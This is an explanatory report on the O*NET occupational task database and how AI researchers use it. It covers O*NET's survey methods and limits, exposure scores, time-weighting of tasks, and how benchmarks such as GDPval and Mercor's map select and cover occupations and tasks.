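# Occupational task databases as the basis for AI capability and usage benchmarks

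## Occupational task databases and the two ways AI researchers use them

An occupational task database lists occupations, with short descriptions of what workers do in each. Governments maintain these databases for career advice, training programs and labor statistics. The US Department of Labor sponsors the American one, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), which anyone can download for free. AI researchers use its task lists as a ready-made inventory of human work. Some build benchmarks, or standard tests, in which a model has to produce the kind of file a professional would deliver. Others sort large samples of chatbot conversations by the job task they resemble. Both kinds of measure depend on how O*NET describes jobs, so this section covers that first.

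### What O*NET contains

The North Carolina Department of Commerce develops O*NET under a federal grant, according to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*. O*NET replaced the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which was first published in 1938 and last updated in 1991. The first O*NET release, in 1998, condensed about 12,000 dictionary entries into roughly a tenth as many occupations. Today's list has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with detailed data, and covers more than 55,000 jobs by O*NET's count. The entries are therefore broad enough that a tax lawyer and a public defender share one.

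Each occupation has a set of task statements, which are one-sentence descriptions of something its workers do. Lawyers have 22, six of which appear in *A benchmark map of the US economy* by Mercor, a company that hires experts to write tests and training data for AI developers. One reads "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases, using knowledge of legal precedents." Another begins "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents" and goes on to name wills, deeds, patent applications and contracts. A third reads "Supervise legal assistants." Each statement counts as one task, although they cover very different amounts of work. A lawyer can draft a simple will in an afternoon and can supervise assistants for thirty years.

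O*NET sorts tasks into core and supplemental ones using task ratings, which are survey scores for how important, relevant or frequent a task is in an occupation. *Task Statements* defines a task as core if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0. All other tasks are supplemental. The results can look odd to an outsider. For example, VAView, a website that republishes O*NET data, lists presenting cases to judges and juries, selecting jurors and questioning witnesses as supplemental tasks for lawyers, presumably because many lawyers never try a case.

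Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so it is hard to compare occupations using the statements alone. For comparisons, O*NET has three levels of work activities, which are broader categories that several occupations can share. For example, O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists "Prepare legal documents" as a detailed work activity for lawyers. Singulariki's *Prepare legal documents*, an unofficial page that draws on O*NET data, links this activity to 20 task statements in 10 occupations. One level up is the intermediate activity "Prepare legal or regulatory documents," and above that is the general activity "Documenting/Recording Information." Paralegals also share detailed activities with lawyers; their entry in O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* includes researching legal materials and working out what precedents imply for a case.

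| Level | Example from lawyers' work | Entries in O*NET | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation with detailed data | Lawyers | 923 | 2019 occupation list, still current |
| Task statement | "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents…" | 18,838 | 31.0 (August 2026) |
| Detailed work activity | Prepare legal documents | 2,087 | 30.3 (May 2026) |
| Intermediate work activity | Prepare legal or regulatory documents | 332 | 30.3 (May 2026) |
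| General work activity | Documenting/Recording Information | 41 | Current overview |

O*NET arranges its activities in a strict tree, recorded in the file *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*. Each detailed activity has one intermediate parent, and each intermediate activity has one general parent. A task, however, can involve several activities, so O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file holds 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities for fewer than 19,000 tasks.

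These totals vary slightly between sources and releases. The overview page gives 325 intermediate activities, while the data file, O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs*, has 332. Mercor's map uses 18,797 task statements, 41 fewer than the August 2026 release, and a well-known study from 2023 used 19,265. A percentage "of all O*NET tasks" therefore needs a release number beside it. The wording and ratings of tasks also change. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August release, which left most others unchanged. A larger overhaul may follow. In June 2026, the Department of Labor invited public comment on how to modernize O*NET in *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), hoping for improvements that included timeliness and granularity.

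### Occupation codes and the link to wages

O*NET has no employment figures of its own. Official employment and wage figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and researchers can link them to O*NET by occupation code. The first six digits of an O*NET code follow the Standard Occupational Classification, which federal statistical agencies share, and the last two mark finer splits. The code for lawyers is 23-1011.00, where the final zeros mean that O*NET and the official statistics cover the same group, so a researcher can attach the official wage directly to the task list. Chief sustainability officers (11-1011.03) are a subset of chief executives (11-1011) and have no official wage figure of their own.

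The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives estimates for about 830 occupations, based on a sample of roughly 1.1 million workplaces. For May 2025, it estimates 3.4 million registered nurse jobs with a mean annual wage of $101,420. Multiplying the two gives a total wage bill of about $345 billion a year. Researchers can use such totals to weight occupations by economic size, so that a result for nurses counts for more than a result for a tiny specialty.

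The wage survey excludes the self-employed and the owners and partners of unincorporated firms, so its figures for lawyers omit solo practitioners and many law partners. For every occupation, the official data link wages only to the job as a whole. No government statistic divides a lawyer's salary among the 22 tasks. Any dollar value for a single task therefore depends on an assumption about how workers divide their time, and Mercor, for example, takes its time shares from a language model's estimates.

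ESCO is the European Union's counterpart to O*NET. It classifies about 3,000 occupations and the skills that go with them, and the European Commission publishes it in 28 languages. ESCO extends the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which the International Labour Organization maintains so that countries can compare their job statistics.

### Exposure scores

Economists were using O*NET to estimate which jobs AI might change long before anyone had a chatbot attempt its tasks and graded the results. Some matched the text of patents to task statements. Others linked AI abilities to the human abilities that O*NET records for each occupation. The approach that shaped later AI research came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They judged whether access to a large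 language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. "No loss" meant that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

Each task or detailed activity got one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot on its own could halve the time.
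- E2, exposure with added software: the chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software that someone might build on top of it could.

An exposure score for an occupation is then a weighted share of its tasks. The study has three versions, where E1 and E2 stand for the share of tasks with that label:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1 and six are E2. Then α is 0.15, β is 0.30 and ζ is 0.45. The averages across occupations under the human labels were similar, at 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46, with core tasks counted twice as much as supplemental ones. β gives E2 tasks half weight to reflect the extra investment needed to build the software. That weight is a round number that nobody measured, and the study's best-known figures depend on it: about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their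 tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The authors, along with contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, labeled all 2,087 detailed activities and some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 labeled all 19,265 tasks. Using a model for this was new, and it was far cheaper than finding people who knew a thousand occupations.

GPT-4 and the human labelers agreed on direct exposure for 80.8 percent of tasks, but chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because each put only about 15 percent of tasks in that category. The correlation between their labels was 0.22. On the wider measure, ζ, they agreed on 82.1 percent of tasks, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. GPT-4 and the human labelers seem to have largely agreed on which work somebody could someday speed up with language-model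 software, but much less on what a chatbot could already do by itself. Some of this agreement came from the researchers adjusting GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to human ones.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human labels were not a gold standard either. The labelers were familiar with language models but knew little about most of the occupations, and they mostly could not see which occupations an activity belonged to. One detailed activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions," covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and an online merchant who e-mails order confirmations, so a single label has to be wrong for one of them. Oddly, barbers came out with fairly high exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how much each task matters to the job.

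These results are best read as history, because the labelers had in mind the chatbots of early 2023, before GPT-4 was in general use. The scores are guesses from one-sentence descriptions, and no model attempted any of the tasks. Mercor still uses the labels to divide O*NET tasks into high and low AI exposure. The method is also still in use. Mercor has a language model read each question in 29 benchmarks and tag it with the matching O*NET tasks, and people who compile usage statistics have models do much the same with conversations.

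### Testing models and sorting conversations

Later researchers replaced the guess with evidence from model performance or from usage. Capability benchmarks provide evidence about whether a model can do the work. In OpenAI's GDPval, for instance, a model produces work products for tasks that experienced professionals wrote, and experts compare them with a human professional's version. The Anthropic Economic Index, a usage index, groups real conversations with the company's Claude models under O*NET tasks and reports the share under each. This is evidence of what people use a model for, but not of how well it does the work.

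The two measures can easily diverge. In the lawyer example, a model might draft leases as well as an experienced attorney but be used little for that task, because firms worry about client confidentiality or already have templates. Conversely, many conversations may fit "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases," but many of the users could be tenants in disputes with landlords. Their questions would count toward a lawyer's task even though no lawyer was involved, and the count would be the same if every answer were wrong.

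The two uses also differ in who picks the tasks. Benchmark builders choose what to test, and they need tasks with a clear request and a result that somebody can grade. Users bring whatever they want help with, often only part of a task, and the index builder has to decide where it belongs. Sometimes there is no right answer in O*NET. Eloundou and colleagues reproduce a task statement about involving parent volunteers in children's activities that appears word for word under both kindergarten teachers and elementary school teachers. A conversation about parent volunteers could be assigned to either occupation, and whichever is chosen will appear to use AI more.

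Percentages from the two sources also have different denominators. A model's 50 percent score on legal work in a benchmark is a share of test items or comparisons, while a 5 percent figure for legal tasks in a usage index is a share of sampled conversations. Neither is a share of lawyers' work, and their ratio is not useful. Some tasks rarely appear in either source. For example, "Supervise legal assistants" produces no file to grade, and few people would ask a chatbot to do it, so missing data on that task is not evidence about whether an AI system could supervise anyone.

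## How task statements and ratings are collected, and where they misdescribe work

O*NET staff draft the task statements, and workers then rate them in a survey. A benchmark or usage index built on O*NET can count only the work described in those statements, and many studies weight that work by the ratings. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, uses the ratings as weights when choosing occupations.

### Writing the statements

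Developers of O*NET's 1990s prototype took 7 to 30 critical tasks per occupation from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, according to *The Data Collection Program*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2010 review *A Database for a Changing Economy*. O*NET now compiles an occupation's initial task list from several internet sources and prints it in a questionnaire, with blank space for respondents to add tasks.

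According to Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*, reviewers decide whether each write-in amounts to a new task, with language-processing software now handling some of the steps. New tasks go into later surveys to collect ratings. They also appear in O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, a separate file that marks each one as new or as a revision and gives the number of job holders who suggested it. Respondents are therefore editing someone else's description of their job, and a task missing from the list is added only if a worker writes it in or O*NET finds it some other way.

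### Surveying workers

The survey contractor, RTI International, samples in two stages. It first draws businesses at random from a list of about 18 million US establishments, favoring industries where the occupation is common. Someone at each business then lists the employees in the target occupations, and RTI randomly selects from that list. The targeted industries may cover as little as half of an occupation's workers. O*NET accepts this because a test on 18 occupations found no systematic difference between 50 percent and 80 percent coverage.

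Every respondent rates the tasks and fills in one of three longer questionnaires on other aspects of the job. An occupation is complete when each of the three questionnaires has at least 15 usable responses, so its task ratings should come from at least 45 people.

For occupations that are rare, new or hard to reach, O*NET recruits experts instead, often through professional associations. An expert needs at least a year's work in the occupation, five years as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some involvement within the past six months. O*NET aims for 20 completed questionnaires per occupation. By the end of 2022 it had completed data collection for 553 occupations this way, and it has since relied more on experts because fewer businesses and employees respond. Experts are not a random sample of the workforce, so O*NET reports their answers unweighted.

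Response rates have fallen steeply. Between 2001 and 2022, 68 percent of eligible businesses and 63 percent of selected employees took part. For 2020–2022 alone, the figures were 39 and 48 percent, so fewer than one in five of the intended workers answered. O*NET adjusts its weights for characteristics such as industry, business size and location, but it cannot adjust for how busy people are, which is a problem for a survey about what people do at work.

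The task questionnaire has three scales:

| Scale | What the respondent answers | What O*NET publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the task is part of the job at all | Percentage who say yes, 0–100 |
| Importance | How important the task is for performing the occupation, from 1 to 5 | Mean rating |
| Frequency | One of seven categories: yearly or less, more than yearly, more than monthly, more than weekly, daily, several times daily, hourly or more | Percentage choosing each category |

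Only people who call a task relevant rate it, so a task that few workers do can have a high importance score.

O*NET publishes the ratings in its *Task Ratings* file, which covers 911 of the 923 occupations that have task lists. The file's 165,780 rows equal nine for each of 18,420 tasks, which leaves about 400 tasks unrated. It also gives sample sizes, confidence intervals, a flag for imprecise values and the date of each rating, but few AI studies seem to use any of this information.

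### What outside reviewers found

Early tests of the survey showed that respondents struggled with the instructions and terminology. The Department of Labor made limited changes, but a review panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, judged them inadequate to ensure that people could understand the questionnaires. The panel also reported criticism that the points on the importance scale were undefined. For example, one nurse might rate a task "very important" because she does it hourly, and another because a mistake could kill someone.

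The evidence of reliability was stronger for task ratings than for most of O*NET. Research the panel reviewed found that job holders can give sound ratings of concrete things such as tasks but are less reliable on abstract ones such as abilities. The psychologist Robert Harvey disputed even this in a presentation to the panel, placing job holders among the least credible sources of such ratings.

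In 2009 the sociologist Michael Handel analyzed O*NET's ratings for 809 occupations, and the council drew on his results. For skills, knowledge, abilities and work activities, O*NET asks how important each item is and what level of it the job requires. Handel found an average correlation of 0.92 between the two answers, so the second question added little. He also objected to the examples that mark points on the level scales. One scale uses arguing a case before the Supreme Court as its example of level six of seven, which discourages ordinary lawyers and everyone else from using the top of the scale.

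These defects matter most for AI studies that use O*NET's ability ratings. Task ratings have no level scale, so they avoid the odd examples, but this also means that no O*NET rating records how difficult a task is. Handel thought complexity was more meaningful to measure than importance, and for judging what an AI system can do, he was surely right.

Small samples add noise to the ratings. On the five-point scales used for all occupations, O*NET reports a typical 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.6 for samples of 15 to 25 people, and plus or minus 1.1 or more for the least precise 5 percent. If task ratings behave similarly, an expert-rated task with a mean importance of 3.3 could have a true mean on either side of the 3.0 cut-off that separates core tasks from supplemental ones.

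### No measure of time

O*NET does not collect data on how long tasks take. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important, though they presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair. Frequency ratings do not measure time spent either, because one phone call and one data analysis each count as one occurrence.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, tried to fill the gap for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. They split the time a worker spends on a task each day into two parts:

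time per day = occurrences per day × hours per occurrence

The number of times a worker does a task each day comes from O*NET's frequency scale. "Hourly or more" counts as seven, "several times daily" as two, "daily" as one, and the rarer categories as fractions. To estimate how long each occurrence takes, the researchers had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of tasks within an occupation and pick the one that takes longer to do once. They discarded ties and low-confidence answers and ranked the tasks by their wins. They then used a solver to search for hours per occurrence that were consistent with the ranking and filled a seven-hour day, leaving an hour of the standard eight for breaks and unlisted work. They had first asked a model to estimate the durations directly, but some of the resulting workdays were longer than people actually work.

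Ranking tasks by duration does little to determine how long each one takes. Suppose a job has two tasks, answering queries (seven times a day) and writing reports (once every two days), and a report takes longer than a query. Queries could take six minutes each and fill a tenth of the day, or 54 minutes each and fill nine-tenths of it, and the ranking would hold either way. Real occupations have more tasks, and the researchers also required a minimum gap in duration between neighbors in the ranking, which narrows the range. In 64 percent of occupations, no solution met all these conditions, so the researchers dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest tasks, until one did.

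Weighting tasks by estimated time can considerably change how much of a job language models appear to affect. Under the weighting that Eloundou and colleagues used, language models could speed up 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks, mostly tasks such as writing treatment plans and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take 16 percent of a therapist's time. For actuaries, the share rises from 37 percent of tasks to 89 percent of time, because a few analytical tasks fill most of the day. Counting core tasks double is a poor substitute for estimating time, because the distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains 1.3 percent of the variation in the estimated hours.

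How far to trust the estimates is harder to say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three main checks:

- They searched for other solutions that also met the constraints. The most different ones they found were on average 1.5 hours away from the published answer, on a distance measure that combines all of an occupation's tasks.
- They had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank tasks by how long one occurrence takes. The correlation with the solver's ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) ran from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources managers. It was statistically significant in every occupation except customer service. Individual workers agreed with their own group about as well.
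- They looked over the frequencies for a few occupations and found them plausible.

The worker study is the most persuasive of these, but it tested only the order of durations. Nobody recorded how workers spent a day, and none of the five occupations involves mainly physical work. A narrow range of solutions shows that the constraints are tight, but tight constraints can still be wrong. The estimates also correlate at 0.55 with earlier ones from Anthropic researchers, who had asked a model directly for each task's share of time. This is weak confirmation because both sets rely on a language model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their confidence cut-off partly to raise this correlation.

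The conversion of frequencies treats "hourly or more" as seven times a day, so a call-center worker who takes 60 calls a day counts as taking seven. This would tend to understate time on short tasks that people repeat all day. It may partly explain why 11 of the study's 25 most AI-exposed occupations dropped off the list after weighting by time. Nine of the 11 were clerical or customer service jobs.

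These weights are probably still better than a plain count of tasks, and researchers already depend on them. Mercor, for example, used them to estimate that 90 percent of American working hours go to tasks with little or no benchmark coverage.

### Statements of unequal breadth

Each statement counts as one task however much work it covers, so its wording can change a result even when the work is the same. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks and four are exposed to AI, including separate statements for treatment plans, treatment records and referrals. The exposed share is 40 percent. If the drafter had combined those three into one statement about client paperwork, the occupation would have eight tasks, two of them exposed, and the share would be 25 percent. Weighting tasks by time mostly removes this problem, because the combined statement would be weighted by the total hours of all three.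 It does not help when a model can do only part of the work that a broad statement covers.

### Slow revision

The US Department of Labor collects survey data for about 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes four to five years. Portions of every O*NET profile are, as advertised, "refreshed annually," but the update may cover only job titles or software lists and leave the task ratings unchanged. For example, if workers in an occupation were last surveyed in 2021, their task ratings predate ChatGPT.

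O*NET can take years to add new kinds of work. US regulators opened the way to routine commercial drone flights in 2016. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that O*NET added drone-related tasks for 55 occupations in release 29.3, which came out in 2025. An AI system working with subject experts identified the tasks, which is faster than waiting for workers to write them in. Remote work is taking even longer to add. In September 2026 O*NET published a plan to expand its measures of working conditions from 57 to 81 in some future release, with remote work and digital collaboration among the new concepts.

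AI may be changing jobs between surveys. Revelio Labs' *The ability to adapt will save your job from AI* (2025) reports that AI-exposed tasks fell from 29 percent of the tasks in job advertisements in early 2022 to 25.5 percent in early 2025. Changes within occupations accounted for 16 percent of the drop, or about half a percentage point. The rest presumably came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, which researchers can track with employment figures and an old task list. O*NET would miss the changes within occupations, which look small so far, but advertisements are an imperfect record of work, and these predate the agents of 2026. If workers now spend much of their day checking what agents produce, the task lists will show it only after somebody adds that task.

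### Work that no statement names

A task statement describes what a worker does but usually omits the materials used, who the work is for and the stage at which it is done. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, give the example of a grant review. Writing one from a prepared dossier differs from writing one after searching an entire archive, because somebody has already chosen the evidence in the dossier. Similarly, an analyst and an auditor might both compile a table of figures from a set of reports, the analyst to reach a conclusion and the auditor to check somebody else's. Much of the knowledge needed for such work is in local files and colleagues' heads.

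Task lists omit some of the work people do. HumRRO, a research organization that works on O*NET, notes that doing a job well also involves helping colleagues, collaborating and adapting when circumstances change. O*NET collects information on working conditions and general activities, and its task lists include some coordination, such as supervising legal assistants. But no task statement covers noticing that a client's two instructions contradict each other and asking about it. AI studies that use only the task lists leave such work out, and if models are worse at it than at the listed tasks, the studies will overstate how much of a job a model can do.

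### Averages, borders and gaps

O*NET publishes one set of ratings per occupation and none for subgroups, partly because the samples are too small. A task can count as core even if a third of respondents say it is not part of their job. The average rating may therefore not describe any worker. If half the workers in an occupation do a task all day and the other half never do it, its average time share is 50 percent. Workers disagreed even within the small groups that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited. Only 55 percent of the customer service representatives produced a ranking that correlated significantly with their group's ranking.

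All the respondents work in the United States, and other countries divide work differently. England divides legal work between solicitors and barristers, for example, while O*NET's lawyers both draft contracts and question witnesses. Researchers who sort conversations from users around the world into O*NET tasks apply an American division of labor to them.

O*NET also leaves out some American workers. It has no task statements for 93 of its occupational titles, mostly military occupations and residual categories such as "Managers, All Other." An economy-wide estimate must either exclude these workers or assume that they resemble workers in other occupations. Missing ratings remove a few more occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) used a release from earlier in the year and had to drop 26 occupations and 846 tasks because they had no importance score.

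### Why researchers use it anyway

O*NET is free, covers nearly the whole US economy in detail, has documented error margins and gives researchers a common unit. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, examined 19 prominent studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET data. Their sample somewhat favors O*NET, because they were looking for methods that scale to every occupation and were writing for the center that develops the database, where Lewis works. But Lee and colleagues, who have no such connection, also call O*NET the most widely used source for this kind of analysis and point out that studies of AI usage that don't use it are hard to compare with earlier results.

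Using the same O*NET tasks across studies makes mistakes easier to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could attach their time estimates to existing exposure labels, task by task, and see which conclusions changed. If each study had its own task list, they would have had to start again for each one. But errors in a shared list affect every study that uses it. If an exposure score and a usage index both rank an occupation highly, some of the agreement may come from how O*NET words its tasks.

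## Choosing which occupations and tasks to test

O*NET has more than 18,000 tasks, and an expert can take days to prepare a realistic test item, so benchmark builders test a small selection. Their choice determines what a score can mean, because success on half of the tasks in the best-paid occupations shows something different from success on half of the chores workers would like to hand off. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has an unusually well-documented selection rule, and several later benchmark builders contrast their work with GDPval.

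### How GDPval's builders chose occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, describe a rule that starts from the national accounts and works down to jobs:

1. Take every sector that contributes more than 5 percent of US GDP. Nine qualify, from real estate (13.8 percent) down to information (5.4 percent).
2. Assign each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, and rank the occupations in each sector by total wages.
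3. Keep the top five in each sector that are "predominantly digital," which means that digital tasks make up at least 60 percent of the job.

The result is 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Eight of the nine sectors have five occupations each. Retail has only four, presumably because no fifth digital occupation has retail as its main employer.

Choosing sectors first produces a different list than ranking all occupations by total wages. Real estate ranks first among the sectors partly because GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they did not own their homes, which generates no wages. The sector still gets five occupations on the list, and the lowest-ranked, concierges, earn $1.8 billion a year in total. The 44 occupations include no teachers, probably because education is too small a sector to meet the 5 percent threshold.

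Assigning occupations to sectors also has odd results. General and operations managers work in every industry, but the rule puts them in retail, and it puts customer service representatives in finance. This affects the test items because OpenAI required its experts to have worked in both the occupation and the sector, so GDPval's general managers are retail managers.

GDPval uses wages to select occupations but not to weight them in the overall score. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, or about 30 per occupation, and the public subset has 220, or five per occupation. General and operations managers collectively earn $477 billion a year, 265 times as much as concierges, but both occupations have five public tasks. The overall score is therefore an average across occupations and has to be reweighted to reflect their total wages.

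### The 60 percent threshold

To decide which occupations were digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each O*NET task as digital (1) or manual (0). They weighted the tasks by their O*NET ratings, dividing each rating by the top of its scale:

adjusted score = (frequency / 7 + importance / 5 + relevance / 100) / 3

weight = adjusted score / sum of adjusted scores for all tasks in the occupation

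The occupation's digital score is the sum of the weights of its digital tasks.

This formula understates differences in how often workers do tasks. Suppose two tasks both have an importance of 4 and a relevance of 90, but workers do one hourly (7 on the frequency scale) and the other once a year (1). Their adjusted scores are 0.90 and 0.61, so the hourly task counts for about one and a half times as much, although workers do it more than a thousand times as often. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency scale is only a set of ordered categories and use it as a rough guide to how central a task is.

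Their worked example is counter and rental clerks, who have 16 tasks:

| Labeled digital | Weight | Labeled manual | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute charges and take payments | 6.97% | Greet customers and discuss what they want to rent | 6.65% |
| Receive orders for services | 6.67% | Rent items, arrange services and accept returns | 6.39% |
| Answer telephones | 6.62% | Inspect and adjust rental items | 6.38% |
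| Provide information about rental items | 6.56% | Receive, examine and tag articles | 6.27% |
| Explain rental fees and policies | 6.53% | Prepare merchandise for display or rental | 5.65% |
| Advise on use and care of merchandise | 6.52% | Allocate sports and recreation equipment | 4.81% |
| Prepare rental forms | 6.23% | | |
| Keep records of transactions | 6.20% | | |
| Reserve items | 5.89% | | |
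| Recommend products and services | 5.67% | | |

The weights of the digital tasks add up to 63.86 percent, so the occupation passes. An unweighted count gives 10 of 16 tasks, or 62.5 percent, so weighting changed the share by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The labels matter far more. Changing any one of the ten digital labels to manual would drop the occupation below 60 percent. Changing the label for recommending products, the task with the least weight of the ten, would lower the score to 58.19 percent. Some of the labels are hard to defend. GPT-4o labeled greeting customers and discussing what they want as manual, but labeled explaining fees, describing items, advising on their care and recommending products as digital, though a clerk might do all five in one conversation at the counter. If GPT-4o had labeled all five manual, the score would be about 39 percent.

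Few of the chosen occupations are this close to the threshold. Recreation workers, at 62.5 percent, are the only others below 70 percent, and ten occupations score 100 percent. Wrong labels may have been a bigger problem among occupations that just missed the threshold and so were not tested.

The researchers could not use the formula for software developers, project management specialists, or financial and investment analysts because O*NET had no task ratings for these occupations, so they counted tasks instead. This made little difference, since GPT-4o labeled nearly all the tasks in those three occupations as digital.

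### Digital work and knowledge work

GPT-4o had to label each task either "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work." Much work, such as meetings, negotiations and court hearings, is neither manual nor done on a computer, and GPT-4o seems to have mostly labeled it digital. Lawyers have a digital score of 1.000, so GPT-4o must have labeled all their tasks digital, including presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants.

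Registered nurses score 0.810, ahead of shipping clerks at 0.73. The nurses' score is reasonable as a measure of whether they work mainly with knowledge, since they observe, record, plan and advise all day, but it is strange as a measure of whether they work mainly on computers. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an earlier benchmark set in a simulated software company, also started from O*NET occupations with many workers, but excluded nurses because the job involves extensive physical labor.

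Patwardhan and colleagues tested their measure by comparing it with a classification by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which scores occupations on analytical, interpersonal, routine and manual work. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on analytical and interpersonal work and lower on manual work. This is good evidence that the measure identifies knowledge work. But the comparison can't show that the chosen occupations are digital, because none of the Acemoglu–Autor scores measures whether people do the work on a computer.

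The test items are less affected, because OpenAI separately screened them for work done primarily on a computer. A nursing item in GDPval requires the model to produce a file, so a good score on it is evidence about the part of nursing that produces files. Readers may wrongly apply the result to the whole job, because the $3 trillion in wages includes all $323 billion that nurses earn, much of it for work at the bedside.

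### Coverage at different levels

Coverage is the share of occupations, tasks, activities or working hours that a benchmark's items touch. The same benchmark can have high coverage of one and low coverage of another. GDPval's public subset touches 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63.4 percent) but 208 of the 1,470 task statements for its 44 occupations (14.15 percent).

A few test items can cover many broad categories of work. A single request to analyze sales data and write a memo could count toward getting information, analyzing data, working with computers and documenting information. Task statements are much narrower, and each chosen occupation has about 33 of them but only five public items. According to the paper's abstract, GDPval covers the majority of work activities, which is true at the broadest level, but the public subset covers about 1 percent of all O*NET task statements.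 The full set has six times as many items and presumably covers more.

Even a task that counts as covered may have been tested only lightly. One item about drafting a will is enough to count as covering the task statement for lawyers that also names patent applications, mortgages and leases.

### The tilt toward programming

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for 43 benchmarks with 72,342 items in total. They included a benchmark if it had the system act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of its tasks resembled real work. Many of the larger benchmarks repeat similar items, so the researchers drew small batches from each until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 items.

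They then gave GPT-5 each item's instructions and a list of O*NET categories, and asked it to choose all that applied. One set of categories runs from job families through occupations to tasks, and the other consists of work activities, which the paper calls skills. GPT-5 found at least one valid job category for 91.2 percent of items and at least one valid activity for 95.5 percent.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked these answers. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 items, and agreement was 90.9 percent for job categories and 89.3 percent for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 items from each benchmark, which would be about 860, and agreed with the model on 92 and 93 percent. In both accounts, people judged answers that GPT-5 had already given. People tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, so agreement would probably have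 been lower if the reviewers had tagged the items without seeing GPT-5's answers. Some items also have no single right answer. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work because of its subject or as computing because it requires programming.

The main finding should survive a fair number of wrong tags. Benchmark items cluster overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6 percent of US employment. Other families get very little, even when much of their work is digital by the researchers' own measure:

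| Job family | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience. A programming task comes with clear instructions, and a computer can check the answer by running it. They also acknowledge that software skills can help with other work, such as when an agent writes code to analyze a budget.

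Their companion finding about activities is weaker. They report that benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when weighted by importance. But an even split among 41 activities would give each one 2.4 percent, so neither share is unusually small. The more convincing point is that the benchmarks contain very little interaction with other people, which nearly every job requires.

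Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5 percent of job categories and 85.4 percent of activities. They define coverage using the full branches of each tree, but these figures match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities. The percentages therefore measure coverage at a very broad level, where one item can be enough to count a whole job family as covered. On the same measure, GDPval's public subset covers 24 of the 41 activities, close to the 26 that OpenAI found with its own tagging.

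### Mercor's benchmark map

Mercor adapted this tagging method for its benchmark map but used a stricter standard. A task counts as covered only if a language model matches it to at least five prompts from the 29 benchmarks on Mercor's list. By this standard the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9 percent. At least one covered task appears in 208 of 923 occupations. (GDPval's 208 is a count of tasks, and the match is a coincidence.)

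| Benchmarks | What is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public subset | General work activities | 26 of 41 | 63.4% |
| GDPval, public subset | Tasks in its 44 occupations | 208 of 1,470 | 14.15% |
| Wang and colleagues' 43 | General work activities | 35 of 41 | 85.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' 43 | Job families | 13 of 23 | 56.5% |
| Mercor's 29 | Occupations with a covered task | 208 of 923 | 22.5% |
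| Mercor's 29 | All O*NET tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 4.9% |
| Mercor's 29 | US working hours | Not a count | About 10% |

The last row comes from Mercor's estimate that 90 percent of working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. That figure depends on the model-based time estimates described in the previous section. It also includes the whole workforce, including cooks, drivers and builders, whose work would be hard to test in a benchmark for software agents, so new tests could not easily cover all of the 90 percent.

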